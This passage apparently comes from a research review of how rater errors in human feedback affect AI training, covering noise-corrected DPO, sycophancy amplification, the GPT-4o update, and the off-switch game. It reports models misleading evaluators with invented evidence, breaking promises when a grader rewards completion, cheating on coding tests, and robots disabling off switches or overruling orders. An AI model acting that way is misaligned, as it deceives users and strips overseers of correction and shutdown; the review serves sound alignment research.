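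Horter argues that mistaken feedback contains useful signals, but this method mostly discards them by giving suspect rankings less weight. Beta always stays between 0 and 1, so a suspect ranking can never count as evidence for the other answer. If every rater had been misled by the bias on a question, the method would have had no sound ranking to rely on. A system that knew the direction of the bias could have reversed the rankings, but mistakenly reversing a ranking does more harm than mistakenly discounting it, because the reversed ranking adds evidence for the wrong answer.

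The method also needed some correct answers in advance. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias to find the biases for which the judge's scores usually pointed the wrong way, then inverted its scores for those biases. They also chose the values of k and theta that best separated sound from biased choices on a validation set. A developer could get correct answers to the Linda problem much more easily than to the question of whether a chatbot's joke is offensive. Every simulated error was a recognised bias with a known right answer, but real raters also have unusual tastes that a judge could mistake for biases.

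*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the choice rule according to how well a rater's feedback should match the rater's true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, this made reward models put more weight on factual accuracy. According to Horter and colleagues, the method estimates how difficult a comparison is from signs such as the time a rater spends on it, and doesn't consider which answer the rater chose. It should therefore help when raters' answers to hard questions are scattered. But if most raters make the same mistake on a hard question, the reward model will still score the wrong answer higher, even with a lower beta for all of them.

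### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer can also estimate a beta for each rater without a judge or any known answers. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (*Relatively Rational*, 2024) estimate the raters' betas and the rewards together, and show that one can infer the raters' relative reliability from their choices.

Suppose two raters compare many pairs of outputs, all with the same reward gap. The first rater picks the better output 90% of the time, and the second picks it 75% of the time. Under the choice rule, beta times the reward gap equals the log odds of picking the better output, which are 2.2 for the first rater and 1.1 for the second. The first rater's beta must therefore be twice the second's, whatever the size of the gap.

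*Finding the Signal in the Spam* takes a similar approach to crowdworkers, some of whom know little about the subject or click through tasks as fast as possible to earn more. Its algorithm, a form of expectation-maximisation, uses the current reward estimates to estimate how reliable each worker is, then uses those reliabilities to improve the reward estimates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

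This should work well against spammers, because people who click at random agree with others only by chance. But it depends on all raters wanting the same thing, as Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge. A careful rater with unusual tastes will also disagree with most of the others, so the algorithm may treat that rater as careless. And if 70% of raters share a bias, such as reliably preferring the longer answer, they will agree with one another, so the algorithm may give them the highest betas and give less weight to the more discerning minority.

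In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues instead look at how much raters agree on each pair of answers. They argue that ordinary training treats pairs that divide raters the same as pairs on which they all agree, so the model fits inconsistent signals too closely. Their method treats the two kinds of pair differently, which also protects more against scattered errors than against errors that raters share.

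### Correcting for a known share of wrong labels

Many developers skip the reward model and train the AI model directly on rankings, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of answers, DPO computes a loss, a number that is high when the model favours the rejected answer. Training lowers the average loss across all pairs, so the model also learns from any rankings that are backwards.

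*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for the case in which a known share e of the rankings is backwards:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss as labelled − e × loss if reversed) / (1 − 2e)

When the error rate e is 0.1, the formula gives 1.125 times the loss for the label as given, minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite label. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the wrong labels. When e is 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

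The formula also works when most labels are wrong. In Horter and colleagues' main experiment, 75% of the rankings favoured the biased answer. When e is 0.75, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss if reversed minus 0.5 times the loss as labelled. Averaged over three biased rankings and one sound one, this is the same as the loss from four sound rankings. A developer who knew the correct value of e would therefore not need the AI judge. But a developer who set e to 0.25 would get the loss from four biased rankings, and the training would look just as successful until someone checked the answers.

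Smaller mistakes in the assumed share of wrong labels do less damage. If a developer assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong when 20% are, the correction leaves the equivalent of 12.5% wrong labels, which is still better than no correction. The risk grows as the assumed share approaches one half. At 45%, the formula multiplies the loss as labelled by 5.5 and subtracts 4.5 times the loss with the label reversed, so a small error in the assumed share or an unlucky sample has a large effect. The guide says that 5% to 20% of labels are wrong in most real data, a range in which small errors in the assumed share do fairly little damage.

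Other methods don't need to know the share of wrong labels so exactly. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several. ROPO gives less weight to uncertain pairs and filters out those that look mislabelled. R3M treats wrong labels as rare outliers. PerpCorrect measures how predictable each answer is to a language model and uses this to find and correct backwards labels, so it reinterprets feedback instead of only discounting it. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for recorded preferences being somewhat inaccurate, on the grounds that people's inconsistency will not disappear with more data.

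A single error rate describes a bias poorly. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this by reversing some of the human comparisons in data collected by Anthropic. In one test the reversals were random, and in another they depended on length, which created a false preference for shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were reversed by length, Dr.DPO, a method designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could be flipped by a small change to the model. Its performance declined more gradually and remained the best of the methods tested. Because it doesn't explicitly model the noise, this result is some evidence that using no error model can be better than using a wrong one.

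Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a more flexible error model for DPO. It separates the person's intended choice from a later stage where the label may be reversed, and lets the chance of reversal vary between comparisons. This can represent a bias towards short answers, which a single error rate cannot do. But the system must then learn many more numbers from the same rankings.

### What happens with real mistakes

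When researchers reverse labels on purpose, they know which labels are wrong. Real data sets have no such record, so even the number of mistakes is uncertain. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human feedback with the ratings of several strong reward models, and found little or no agreement on over 25% of the data. They take this as a sign that much of the feedback is unreliable, but some of the disagreements may come from errors in the reward models or differences in taste.

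Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied more realistic mistakes by using feedback from small language models and from people working under time pressure. They first trained models to imitate unreliable example answers, then applied DPO to unreliable comparisons. DPO did not improve the models further. They recommend working on improving the example answers instead.

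That result concerns ordinary DPO, so a good error model might have made the comparisons useful. To find out, researchers could ask raters to compare pairs of answers in a hurry, then ask careful experts to judge the same pairs with plenty of time. They could train one model on the unaltered hurried rankings, and others after deleting, discounting or reversing the suspect ones. Testing the models against expert judgements set aside for that purpose would show which treatment came closest to what careful people prefer, and how much an inaccurate error model worsened the results.

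## Does training amplify the errors that remain?

Every correction described so far leaves some errors. A consistency check misses raters who are consistently wrong, an error model is only roughly right, and AI judges have their own biases. Developers could tolerate most of these errors if they stayed the same size, but training can amplify them. It pushes an AI model towards answers that score highly, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because raters tend to overrate answers like it.

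### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. He argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the theory that best predicts their ratings has to include those errors. A system that learns to predict ratings therefore learns what people approve of, which is not quite what they want. If it then maximises approval, it will favour cases where people wrongly approve. Yudkowsky adds that a powerful enough system could also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters, so a high rating never proves that an action was good.

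He concludes that an AI system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who give them. Such a system would be far more capable than a chatbot, and RLHF stops well short of perfect maximisation, partly because developers penalise the model for drifting from its starting version. But the earlier steps of his argument also apply to ordinary chatbots, where researchers can test them.

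Yudkowsky worries about regular errors in human feedback, but their regularity also allows an error model to correct them. Training can therefore exploit only the regular errors that the error model leaves out. The disagreement is about how much damage those errors can do.

### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose an AI model gives three kinds of answer to a question, and the reward model misjudges only one of them.

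| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering but wrong | 5% | −1 | 3 |

The reward model scores 95% of answers correctly. Suppose the system writes several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of showing a flattering one | Average score | Average true quality |
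|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.96 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.92 | −0.77 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers helps, because it usually replaces a poor answer with a sound one. A larger set is likely to include a flattering answer, which always scores highest. As the set grows, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

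Random errors do less harm. If the errors follow a bell curve, vary as much as true quality does and are unrelated to it, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is still 1.8 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.5 if the scores were perfect. About half of its lead in score is due to luck.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to best-of-N. In an idealised version of RLHF with a penalty for drifting, the share of each kind of answer after training is

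new share ∝ old share × exp(w × score)

where w is the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the example, flattering answers grow from 5% to 20% when w is 1 and to 67% when w is 3.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It compares answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it. Under light pressure, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if most score badly. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

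They also traced the scores back to the raters. A majority of votes for agreement doesn't determine whether training favours it, because lopsided votes affect the scores more than narrow ones. Suppose an agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes against each of nine clumsy corrections, but only 1% against a tenth, excellent correction. Under the standard choice rule with beta at 1, the agreeing answer scores 0.4 points above each clumsy correction and 4.6 points below the excellent one. The corrections therefore have the higher average score, and light pressure would make the model more truthful.

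Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. In the example, with w at 3, this penalty is 1.21 points. Flattering answers then stay at 5%, while sound ones still grow from 50% to 95%. The penalty requires a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty.

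### Early evidence from human ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards sycophancy in Anthropic's data on which answers people found more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

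The researchers then optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model picked more truthful answers when the researchers added text in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could apparently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

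Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can raise human approval without improving the work. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

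| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every one.

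In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' results therefore illustrate what a badly flawed reward can do, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

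### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and none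 of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues consider the episode consistent with their theory. It was not a controlled experiment. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake. But it shows how an error can escape notice when the same kind of feedback is used twice. Users' approval helped to train the model and then, in the trial, helped to persuade OpenAI to release it.

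### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

A reward model can also give a feature more weight than the raters did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest about the same, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed more than half the time.

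People were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). Part of the 39.4% may be noise, since a majority of three people is not a very stable standard, but noise would not explain why the two correlations have opposite signs.

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of comparisons where only one of the two answers used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts who write good answers also use technical terms. Under the standard choice rule, this slight preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18 points. But a system that always picks the higher score will choose the answer with jargon every time the two are otherwise equal.

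Reward models were about as biased towards sycophancy as people, who chose the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, but AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI could therefore make sycophancy worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs in which the rewritten answer was marked as the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the average gap between how often models and people chose the rewritten answers fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

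Recent work also suggests that raters like agreement less than the early studies implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with true or reasonable claims from agreement with claims that needed correction. In three human preference datasets, it compared how often raters chose the more agreeable answer with how often they chose the less agreeable one.

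| Data | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and those in Anthropic's data by 3.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate answers to their own questions would be more biased towards agreement. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, but the three projects differ in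 too many other ways to confirm it.

A reward model may still overgeneralise from such data. If most users in the data are right, raters will mostly be right to reward agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in itself. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and on roughly 30–40% of the questions the endorsements scored higher on average. When they applied best-of-N to those questions, sycophancy rose as the number of answers to choose from grew. On the other questions, the same procedure made the model more truthful. Training therefore amplifies good judgement as well as bad, and the overall effect depends on how many questions there are of each kind.

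### Models that try to please the grader

So far, the AI model has exploited errors without needing to know that anyone was grading it. A model that does know could work out what the grader wants and aim for that directly, including on tasks it has never seen.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If a model tries to do what the grader rewards, its two copies should behave differently.

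In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could act very honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern. When the documents instead concerned harmless coding style choices, the influence of the grader's preference also grew during training, on average across 14 coding tests. That influence changed little in tests of conflicts between users, company leaders and the law.

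Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They compared it with the original model on a choice between two coding styles. Switching the grader's preference shifted the original model's choice by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats the model had learned, so it seems to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

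This is the closest experimental support for Yudkowsky's worry, because a model that aims at the grader's approval has a reason to exploit any error the grader makes. But it comes from one training run, and later safety training might have changed the result. The invented grader was a program that scores code, and nobody has yet shown that models trained mainly on human ratings come to treat human raters the same way. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways.

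### When students outdo their teachers

There is also evidence that a model can learn what its teachers meant despite their mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak AI model as a stand-in for fallible people. They trained the weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

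share of gap closed = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and closed about half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. If those accuracies were 60% and 90%, closing half the gap would mean reaching 75%. GPT-4 closed nearly 80% of the gap when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's.

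Students did much worse at the task most relevant here, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where they usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors may be easier to copy than a weak model's, since strong models are trained on so much human writing. The human-written text used to train their students may also have contained the relevant knowledge, which would be less likely for tasks that no person can do.

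Whether a student copies the errors depends largely on whether it can predict them. Suppose 75% of the labels are correct and the student can already usually tell which answers are better.

| The 25% of wrong labels | Share of labels matched by picking the better answer | Share matched by the best available rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75% | 75% |
| Always favour an answer that is longer by a certain amount | 75% | 100% |

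In the first row, no rule predicts the labels better than picking the better answer, so nothing in training pushes the student to learn anything else. In the second row, a student matches every label if it also learns the raters' preference for longer answers, so training will reinforce that preference. This is Yudkowsky's point about prediction. However, the student may learn the simple idea of a better answer before it learns the exceptions, so stopping training early may help. Rewarding the student for trusting its own view also helps, but it will entrench any mistakes the student already had.

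An error model is another possible solution, because it can attribute the extra votes for longer answers to rater bias and fit every label without inferring that people want longer answers. A variable beta at least gives suspect labels less weight.

Ye and colleagues failed to improve models by training them on unreliable comparisons, which also suggests that preference data is the difficult case. Shapira and colleagues' results are more hopeful. They found that optimisation reduces sycophancy on most questions, so a reward model fitted to imperfect ratings can still improve the model it trains.

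### How sycophantic models are now

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with claims that deserved a challenge. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so training on human feedback does not make the problem unavoidable. The messages were deliberately difficult, so rates in everyday use are probably lower. The tests included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

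Models agreed more readily with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. The average rate was 34.2% for those users and 14.0% for the most open-minded ones. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised the overall rate by 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. It occurred without further training, so better ratings alone may not remove it.

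The researchers also measured amplification during training with AI feedback. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the copies grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. The difference was still growing when training ended, but it was small, even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

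Some sycophancy begins before anyone collects ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the first stage of training to release. Models trained only to predict text already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger.

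When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their correct answers. After further training, every model gave in more often. The increase began when developers trained the models to imitate example answers, before they used any preference data. Training on preferences then made giving in less common in the Tülu 3 family of models, while in the OLMo 2 family it became more common at each stage.

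Yao and colleagues also explain why a common measure, how often a model changes its answer after a user's suggestion, can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs the model's initial confidence. A suggestion worth 2 points (in log odds) will overturn an initial answer that leads by 1 point but not one that leads by 4. Training tends to increase these leads, so a model may change its answer less often, even when the user is right, while giving just as much weight to what the user says.

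### What would show that amplification is manageable

The most direct test would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment without the bugs, using current models and several levels of optimisation pressure. Ordinary raters and careful experts with plenty of time would both judge the outputs. If expert and ordinary approval rose together, even on work where ordinary raters miss many errors, the remaining errors would be doing little harm. If expert approval peaked and then fell, as quality does in the best-of-N example, developers could still stop near the peak, provided they could find it with a small, affordable sample of expert judgements.

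For sycophancy, developers could measure how often their reward model favours agreement with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues found a rate of 30–40%. This would need to fall close to zero, and stay there when developers test the reward model on answers from the newly trained model. A penalty for agreement should also reduce sycophancy as measured by people and by a detector not used in training. If only the detector used in training showed an improvement, the model would probably have learned to evade it.

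Two further results would be evidence about stronger systems. The first would be that the grader's preferences gain no influence over several training runs in a version of Højmark and colleagues' test that is run at more than one company and includes safety training. The second would be that a student model trained on real people's comparisons, including their systematic errors, closes most of the gap to a student trained on careful expert judgements, rather than the about 10% that Burns and colleagues found.

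## When should a system follow the intention instead of the instruction?

People who give instructions to a finished AI system make the same kinds of mistake as the raters who shape it before release. Horter imagines someone who comes home to a robot with a heavy bag of groceries and tells it to "just toss it wherever". A robot that took this literally would hurl the bag at the wall.

In Horter's robot project, when an instruction looks wrong, a language model suggests what the person most likely meant, and the robot can then check. If someone asks for a tomato and there are none in the house, the robot might offer a similar ingredient. If someone tells it to put dishes in the dishwasher and some aren't dishwasher-safe, it might ask before loading them.

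The tomato case is easier, because the robot can't obey. With the dishes, it can obey and load them, correct the order by washing the delicate ones by hand, ask, or refuse. Asking seems right for the dishes, but a system that questioned every order would be useless, and sometimes there is no time to ask.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what people give up if a robot always does as they say. In its model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot takes either that action or a different one. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot has to learn them from the orders, some of which are mistaken.

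An obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot uses orders as evidence to estimate what the person wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate.

Milli and colleagues proved that an ideal robot that infers what a person wants from their orders never does worse on average than an obedient one. This is because the ideal robot takes the action with the highest expected value given all the orders so far, and it can always choose the action the person just ordered. It behaves exactly like the obedient robot only if the person never errs. Otherwise it gains an advantage, and with enough orders it does as well as if the person had never made a mistake.

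Suppose an owner asks for coffee or tea each morning, always prefers the same one, and names the wrong drink 10% of the time. The robot starts by treating the two preferences as equally likely. If the first order is for coffee, there is a 90% chance that the owner prefers coffee, so the robot obeys. If the owner orders coffee again the next day and tea on the third, the chance that the owner prefers coffee is again 90%, so the robot brings coffee despite the order. In the long run it serves the right drink every morning, while an obedient robot serves the wrong one on one morning in ten.

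The drawback is that the inferring robot eventually ignores one order in ten. It can do better than the obedient robot only by disobeying, because the two get the same result whenever it follows an order. The possible gain is larger for people who make more mistakes, but the robot needs longer to achieve it because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want. If the owner named the wrong drink 30% of the time, the same three orders would give odds of only 7 to 3 in favour of coffee.

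### What the robot leaves out

The ideal robot has a correct model of human error, sensible starting probabilities and a complete list of what the person might care about, but no real robot has all three.

Suppose the owner prefers tea on hot days, which are 20% of the total, and coffee on the rest. The owner still names the wrong drink 10% of the time. The table shows the long-run results.

| Robot | Orders it follows | Days with the right drink |
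|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 100% | 90% |
| Infers, but ignores the weather | 74% | 80% |
| Infers, and considers the weather | 90% | 100% |

The second robot gets far more orders for coffee than for tea, so it concludes that the owner prefers coffee and treats every order for tea as a mistake. In 100 days it overrules 26 orders for tea, but the owner wanted tea on 18 of those days, so an obedient robot would have served this owner better.

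Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that a person might care about. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full advantage over an obedient robot. For example, a coffee robot that also tracked the day of the week would have to learn about hot Mondays and hot Tuesdays separately, so it would take longer to start overruling orders. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

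Milli and colleagues also considered how much the robot should rely on its initial beliefs about what its owner prefers. Suppose it begins with an 80% probability that the owner prefers coffee, and the first order is for tea. If the robot assumes that 10% of orders are mistaken, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of tea, and it obeys. If it assumes 25%, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of coffee, and it brings coffee. A robot that ignored its initial beliefs and picked whichever preference best explained the orders would bring tea at either error rate. They proved that, for people who follow the standard choice rule, this simpler robot obeys a first order whenever any robot that infers preferences would, and that assuming the wrong beta never changes what it does.

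An order that a robot can't explain can also be a sign that its model is incomplete. Suppose a robot assumes that its owner cares only about how spicy soup is, and either always wants more spice or always wants less. It can explain an order for the mildest or the hottest soup, but not one for the medium soup. If the owner orders the medium soup because it has mushrooms, the robot should treat the order as evidence that its model is missing something. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking how many it could explain. It then stayed obedient unless it could explain nearly all of them. This robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when its model was missing features, and equally well when none were missing.

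However, the check would not help the tea drinker. With only two drinks to choose from, any single order fits some preference, so the robot that ignores the weather would pass the check and then start overruling orders for tea. The check detects a missing factor only if some orders are impossible to explain without it.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Their theorem supports letting robots decide only if the robot's model is right. Erring on the side of obedience is safer when the person's mistakes do little harm, as with drinks, than when they do a lot. The paper's example of an order the robot should ignore is a child accidentally switching a self-driving car to manual.

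### Why a robot might let people switch it off

An order to stop is a special case, because people rely on it when the system has gone wrong. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it couldn't then achieve the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

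If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, and the robot has the same objective. This is true even if the robot is confident that the action is good.

People make mistakes, so the robot has to compare its own judgement with theirs. Suppose the action is worth 10 points if good and −10 if bad, and the person decides wrongly at a fixed rate.

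| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, person never errs | Person errs 10% of the time | Person errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

When an action's possible benefit and harm are equal, the robot should wait for a person only if that person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot is 60% sure that its action is right, it should wait even for someone who errs 30% of the time. If it is 95% sure, it should act without waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people follow the standard choice rule, and so make fewer errors when more is at stake, but they find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors.

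Even a confident robot can do better by waiting for a person to decide when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of gaining 10 points and a 1% chance of losing 500. Acting at once is worth 4.9 points on average. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.4, even though the robot is much less likely to be wrong than the person.

A robot that is certain about a person's preferences will defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always consider this a flaw. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car's goal is clear and the child can't judge how well it is driving. They add that this argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

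But a system can be certain and wrong. A robot like the one that ignored the weather would become more and more confident that its owner wanted coffee, and the same could happen with a more dangerous mistake. The robot would then have little reason to let people switch it off, just when they most needed to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that even a robot that knows exactly what someone wants may lack some fact that the person knows, and so choose an action that the person knows to be disastrous.

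Developers can't solve this just by making robots less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They found that adding uncertainty beyond that makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain keeps waiting for permission and gets little done.

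The game also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide whether to act. This is another reason to build an emergency stop that works whatever the robot infers, although stopping a car on a motorway or a surgical robot during an operation can itself be dangerous.

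### Noticing that something is missing

The robots in these models know their options and what the order means. Real instructions are vaguer, and a system may not notice that one is faulty. An April 2016 article on Robohub gives as examples an order to wash clothes that are already clean and a preschooler's order to throw a ball out of a window. It says that recognising such dangers takes a great deal of background knowledge. Language models now have much of this knowledge, which is why Horter uses them to guess what people meant.

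Knowing what people generally want doesn't reveal what a particular person wants. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tested AI agents on 290 preferences, such as where to put things and which task to do first. The instructions left the preference out, so the agents had to infer it from a few examples of earlier behaviour. When told the preference, the strongest models planned some kinds of task almost without error. The models did much worse when they had to infer it, and without the examples accuracy fell by more than a third. So most of the difficulty was in working out what the person wanted.

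The agents recovered much of the lost accuracy when they stated the preference they had inferred before acting on it. This would also help users, because if a robot says "I'll put the glasses on the top shelf, as you did last time", its owner can object before it starts. The benchmark tests whether agents can infer a preference, but an agent that does this poorly might still do well by asking a sensible question.

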